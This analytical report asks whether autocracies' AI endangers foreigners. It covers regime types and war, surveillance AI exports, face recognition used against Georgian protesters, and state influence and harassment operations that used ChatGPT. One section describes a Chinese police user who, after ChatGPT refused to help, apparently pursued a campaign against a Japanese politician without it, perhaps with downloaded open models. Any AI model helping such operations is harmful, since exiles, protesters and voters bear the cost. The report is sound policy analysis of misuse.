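Courts, legislators and voters can restrain their own government but have little power over a foreign one. Amodei considers foreign autocracies a serious threat and wants democracies to keep powerful AI from them. Some critics reply that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people. A country can be repressive at home without attacking anyone, and democracies start wars too, so these critics would first ask whether a country is aggressive.

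Those who think an autocracy's AI endangers other countries mainly argue that AI lets repressive governments harm people abroad without invading. They can sell surveillance systems to other rulers, plant false stories in foreign media, or harass critics who have fled.

### Which autocracies start wars

The idea that democracies are more peaceful goes back at least to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Its best-supported version, known as the democratic peace, is the narrower claim that established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars with each other. Democracies do fight autocracies, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Realists, who think that states respond mainly to power and threats, argue that all political systems conduct foreign policy in much the same way.

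The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared autocracies with each other in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She sorted them by whether other members of the elite could remove the leader and whether civilians or soldiers were in charge. She then counted militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) summarise and criticise her results in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*.

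| Weeks's type | Closest type in this report | Who can remove the leader | Example | Disputes started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Party | Civilian elites | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | About as many as democracies |
| Junta | Military | Other officers | Argentina in the early 1980s | More than democracies |
| Boss | Personalist, civilian leader | Nobody | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | More than democracies |
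| Strongman | Personalist, military leader | Nobody | Uganda under Idi Amin | More than democracies |

Weeks argues that a leader whom others can dismiss will probably lose his job if he loses a war, so he avoids wars he isn't confident of winning. Bosses and strongmen lose more of their wars but are far more likely to stay in office after a defeat.

A threat model with a single category for autocracies would therefore overestimate the risk of war from party regimes and underestimate it from personalist ones. China is the hardest case to classify. Weeks generally classed it as a machine after 1976, and Dan Reiter inferred that it was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. But China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands. If other party leaders can no longer remove him, China would count as a boss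 regime under Weeks's theory.

One of her reviewers, Alexander Downes, pointed out that some civilian governments, such as imperial Germany's, faced powerful armies that could push them towards war or start one without clear approval. Another, Alex Weisiger, noted that the Gulf monarchies fit none of the four types and suggested that Communist ideology might explain some of the results.

Weeks's evidence comes from wars fought without powerful AI, and AI could weaken the restraint she describes. If an obedient robot army let a party leader rule without the politburo, he would become a boss, and his country could become more dangerous abroad. AI could also make victory look almost certain, which would give elites who fear defeat less reason to object to a war. The same is true of voters in a democracy, so this second effect is a reason to worry about any country with a large military lead,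 whatever its regime.

### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

A government can also endanger foreigners by helping their own rulers repress them. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals for face recognition and related surveillance technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Companies in other countries made more than 70 percent of the deals.

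The economists used an older democracy scale called Polity to divide the buyers into mature democracies and a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies. The averages below cover the 100 largest economies.

| Deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

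Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, partly because they are richer. When Beraja and colleagues write that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, they mean relative to other frontier technologies, such as robots and drones. After allowing for distance and the size of each economy, these countries were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import those other technologies from a given country, but only about half a point less likely to import surveillance AI.

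The seller's country makes a clearer difference. By a similar comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. China's other frontier exports didn't show this pattern, and neither did American exports of surveillance AI. Corporate ethics probably don't explain the difference, because only 3 of the 23 American companies in the data had published limits on such sales, and American exports were no more skewed towards autocracies before the first of these policies in 2018 than afterwards.

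The timing of the deals suggests that buyers were responding to unrest. In years when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. It had not risen before the unrest. The estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error extends to zero or close to it. The economists found no such increase in mature democracies, or in purchases of American AI.

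Democracies also sell a lot of this technology. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, with 124 deals, behind China with 158. The German company Bosch supplied security equipment for a bridge linking Hong Kong, Macau and mainland China. An Israeli company sold investigative software to Brazil's federal police, and an American company announced a deal with Kuwait.

Beraja and colleagues found that election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The decline was about as large for buyers of American AI, although that estimate was less certain. Mature democracies that bought Chinese AI showed no clear decline. The researchers don't claim that the purchases caused the decline, since a ruler who wants more control may both buy cameras and rig elections.

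They also report that 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 lighter importers. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about one time in nine.

The data come mostly from company announcements and news reports, so they miss secret deals. They include sales to private companies, and they record what buyers bought but not how they used it. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese surveillance exports follow a political pattern, but weak evidence that the exports keep autocrats in power.

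Carrozza and colleagues think these exports matter most in countries that are becoming autocratic and lack China's network of local informants and officials. They list Myanmar's junta and the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia as interested buyers. The African governments that bought Chinese cameras also ranged from democratic to autocratic.

### Russian software and Georgian protesters

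Georgia shows how an imported system can work in a country that is becoming autocratic. The country became a candidate for European Union membership in 2023. After a disputed parliamentary election in October 2024, the government suspended the accession process, and people began protesting every evening in the capital, Tbilisi.

*Gefilmt, bestraft, zum Schweigen gebracht* (Beridze, 2026) describes Nino, a university lecturer in her forties. In March 2025 a court summoned her for blocking a road two and a half months earlier. The authorities had used face-recognition software to identify her in footage from cameras around the parliament. The video showed her trying to cross the road while other demonstrators came towards her. She was fined 5,000 lari, about €1,620, but the court never sent her the notice. Five months later she found her bank accounts frozen, and she had to crowdfund the money.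 She now rarely goes to protests because she can't afford another fine.

Georgia changed its laws along with the technology. In 2024 it banned covering one's face at protests, which makes face recognition more useful, and raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari. By 2026 it had made both acts crimes and required people to notify the state even to gather on a pavement.

Beridze argues that the Russian-made software and the camera network helped the authorities break the movement when violence alone had failed. But hundreds of people were still protesting every evening in June 2026, and the tenfold increase in the fine would have discouraged many people even if police had identified protesters by eye. Nino's experience is good evidence that the system made punishment easier, but it can't show how much of the decline in protests the system caused.

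Russian software harmed Georgians without Russia attacking Georgia. But it led to fines only because Georgian officials wanted to find protesters and a court was willing to punish a woman for crossing a road. In a threat model for exports, the seller's regime mainly affects who has access to the technology, while the buyer's regime determines how its use is constrained and how well the country can recover from misuse.

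### Influence campaigns from Russia and Iran

Other operations reach foreigners without help from their own governments. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, whose operators used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators worked across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They set up a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. They also claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis in the Second World War and killed Poles and Jews.

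A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning supporters of Bandera from entering the country. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), this appeared to be the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had found. But the operators also took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their own reports are a poor measure of their success.

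The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

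The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, which saved them some work but helped OpenAI catch them. The Iranian operators used it to make their English convincing. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago. OpenAI thought both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

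It is also unclear how far either government was responsible. OpenAI found signs that the Russian operators belonged to a group reported to have succeeded the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. It couldn't identify the Iranian operators and thought they might be a commercial firm working for a client. Publication also doesn't show that the articles changed any reader's mind. The campaigns are good evidence that AI can help foreign operators get published, but they don't establish that autocratic governments have gained much political influence from it.

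### Chinese police and critics abroad

Exiles are the clearest case of a government extending its domestic repression abroad. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes banned accounts whose users had ChatGPT debug a social media monitoring tool. They also had it draft promotional material on how the tool's results might go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests overseas. The promotional material shows intent, but not that the tool worked.

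OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains more evidence of cross-border reach. The company banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to one report, 300 people worked on these operations in the user's province alone. OpenAI's investigators then looked for traces of the operations online.

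| What the user reported | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such posts were spreading on the Chinese internet |
| Operators filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo's account on X and created dozens of imitations | X had restricted his account by November 2025, and its search results showed imitations instead |
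| Operators published personal information about more than 20 dissidents | A website with the same unusual name existed, and OpenAI had linked it to a Chinese influence operation in 2024 |
| Operators posed as American immigration officials to threaten a dissident | Nothing that confirmed or disproved it |

These findings are consistent with the user's account, although OpenAI couldn't prove who had filed the complaints against Hui. Most of the public posts reached few people. The user's unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. But a campaign to silence one person doesn't need a large audience. According to the reports, some dissidents had become less active or given up, though Hui and several other targets were still posting in late November 2025.

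AI's role is harder to establish than the harassment itself. The user described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but the operations also relied on hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts, many fake. American prosecutors had accused Chinese officers of similar harassment in 2023. AI probably lets each operator follow more people in more languages, though nobody has measured by how much.

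This case weakens the objection that autocracies repress only people inside their borders. Weeks's evidence suggests that party regimes are relatively unlikely to start wars, but their police can still threaten critics in other countries. The main constraints on attacks against exiles are social media platforms and the host country's police. Attackers can also use the platforms, as they apparently did when false complaints led X to restrict Hui's account.

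### Open models and the origin of misuse

In October 2025 the same Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, but they had almost no audience, and the most-watched version of one video had four views.

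OpenAI could refuse because the user had to send the request to its servers. People can run an open model, meaning one with published weights, on their own computers, where its developer can't see or block the requests. According to one of the user's reports, police teams in the province had experimented with three open models: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both from China, and YOLOv8, an image-recognition model from a company outside China. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Nobody outside the operation knows whether an open model helped to plan the Takaichi campaign or the officers planned it themselves.

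Open models weaken the link between the regime where an AI system is built and the regime where it is misused. Police in a democracy or a gang in Myanmar can use a model published by a Chinese company without China's help, and Chinese police can likewise use an American company's open model without America's consent. Closed systems are also often built in one country and used in another.

| Case | Where the AI came from | Who used it | Who could cut off access |
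|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in Georgia | Russia | Georgian authorities | Possibly the supplier |
| Campaign in Latin America | United States | Operators in Russia | OpenAI, once it noticed |
| Fake journalists | United States | Operators in Iran | OpenAI, once it noticed |
| Harassment of exiles | China and elsewhere, reportedly | Chinese police | Nobody, for models already downloaded |

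A democratic lead in AI would therefore give little protection against misuse that needs only a model anyone can download. Stricter refusals at American companies would not be enough either, though they still have some value. The Russian and Iranian operators disguised their location to use ChatGPT even though free alternatives existed, which suggests they found it better or more convenient. Using ChatGPT also gave OpenAI a chance to discover them. If open models become good enough for the same work, they will have less reason to take that risk.

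The country of origin still matters for some systems. The supplier of a camera network may keep some control through maintenance. Origin would matter even more for a powerful AI whose developer kept the weights secret, because the government with authority over that developer might be the only one able to use it. Amodei's argument about conquest concerns AI of this kind, so today's freely available models provide little evidence for or against it.

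### How to settle the question

Researchers could test the effect of surveillance exports by comparing similar cities where a Chinese supplier narrowly won or lost a contract. If police arrested as many protesters with a German or American system as with a Chinese one, the seller's regime would matter much less than the buyer's. Researchers could also compare these cities with ones that bought no system to measure how much the technology itself adds to arrests.

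A survey could follow a random sample of exiles from many countries for several years and record who received threats and who stopped speaking publicly. Including exiles from party, military and personalist regimes would show whether the pattern Weeks found for war also holds for harassment. The platforms could add their records of coordinated complaints, which outsiders can't see.

War is much harder to study because there are few cases and no country has yet fought with powerful AI. Before such a war happens, researchers could check whether party leaders who automate their armies can still lose their jobs after a foreign policy failure. If they can't, past wars by party regimes would be a poor guide to what those leaders will do.

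Leaked work records from a police unit would be the best evidence on open models. They could show which tasks officers gave to a downloaded model after a closed one refused, and which they abandoned.
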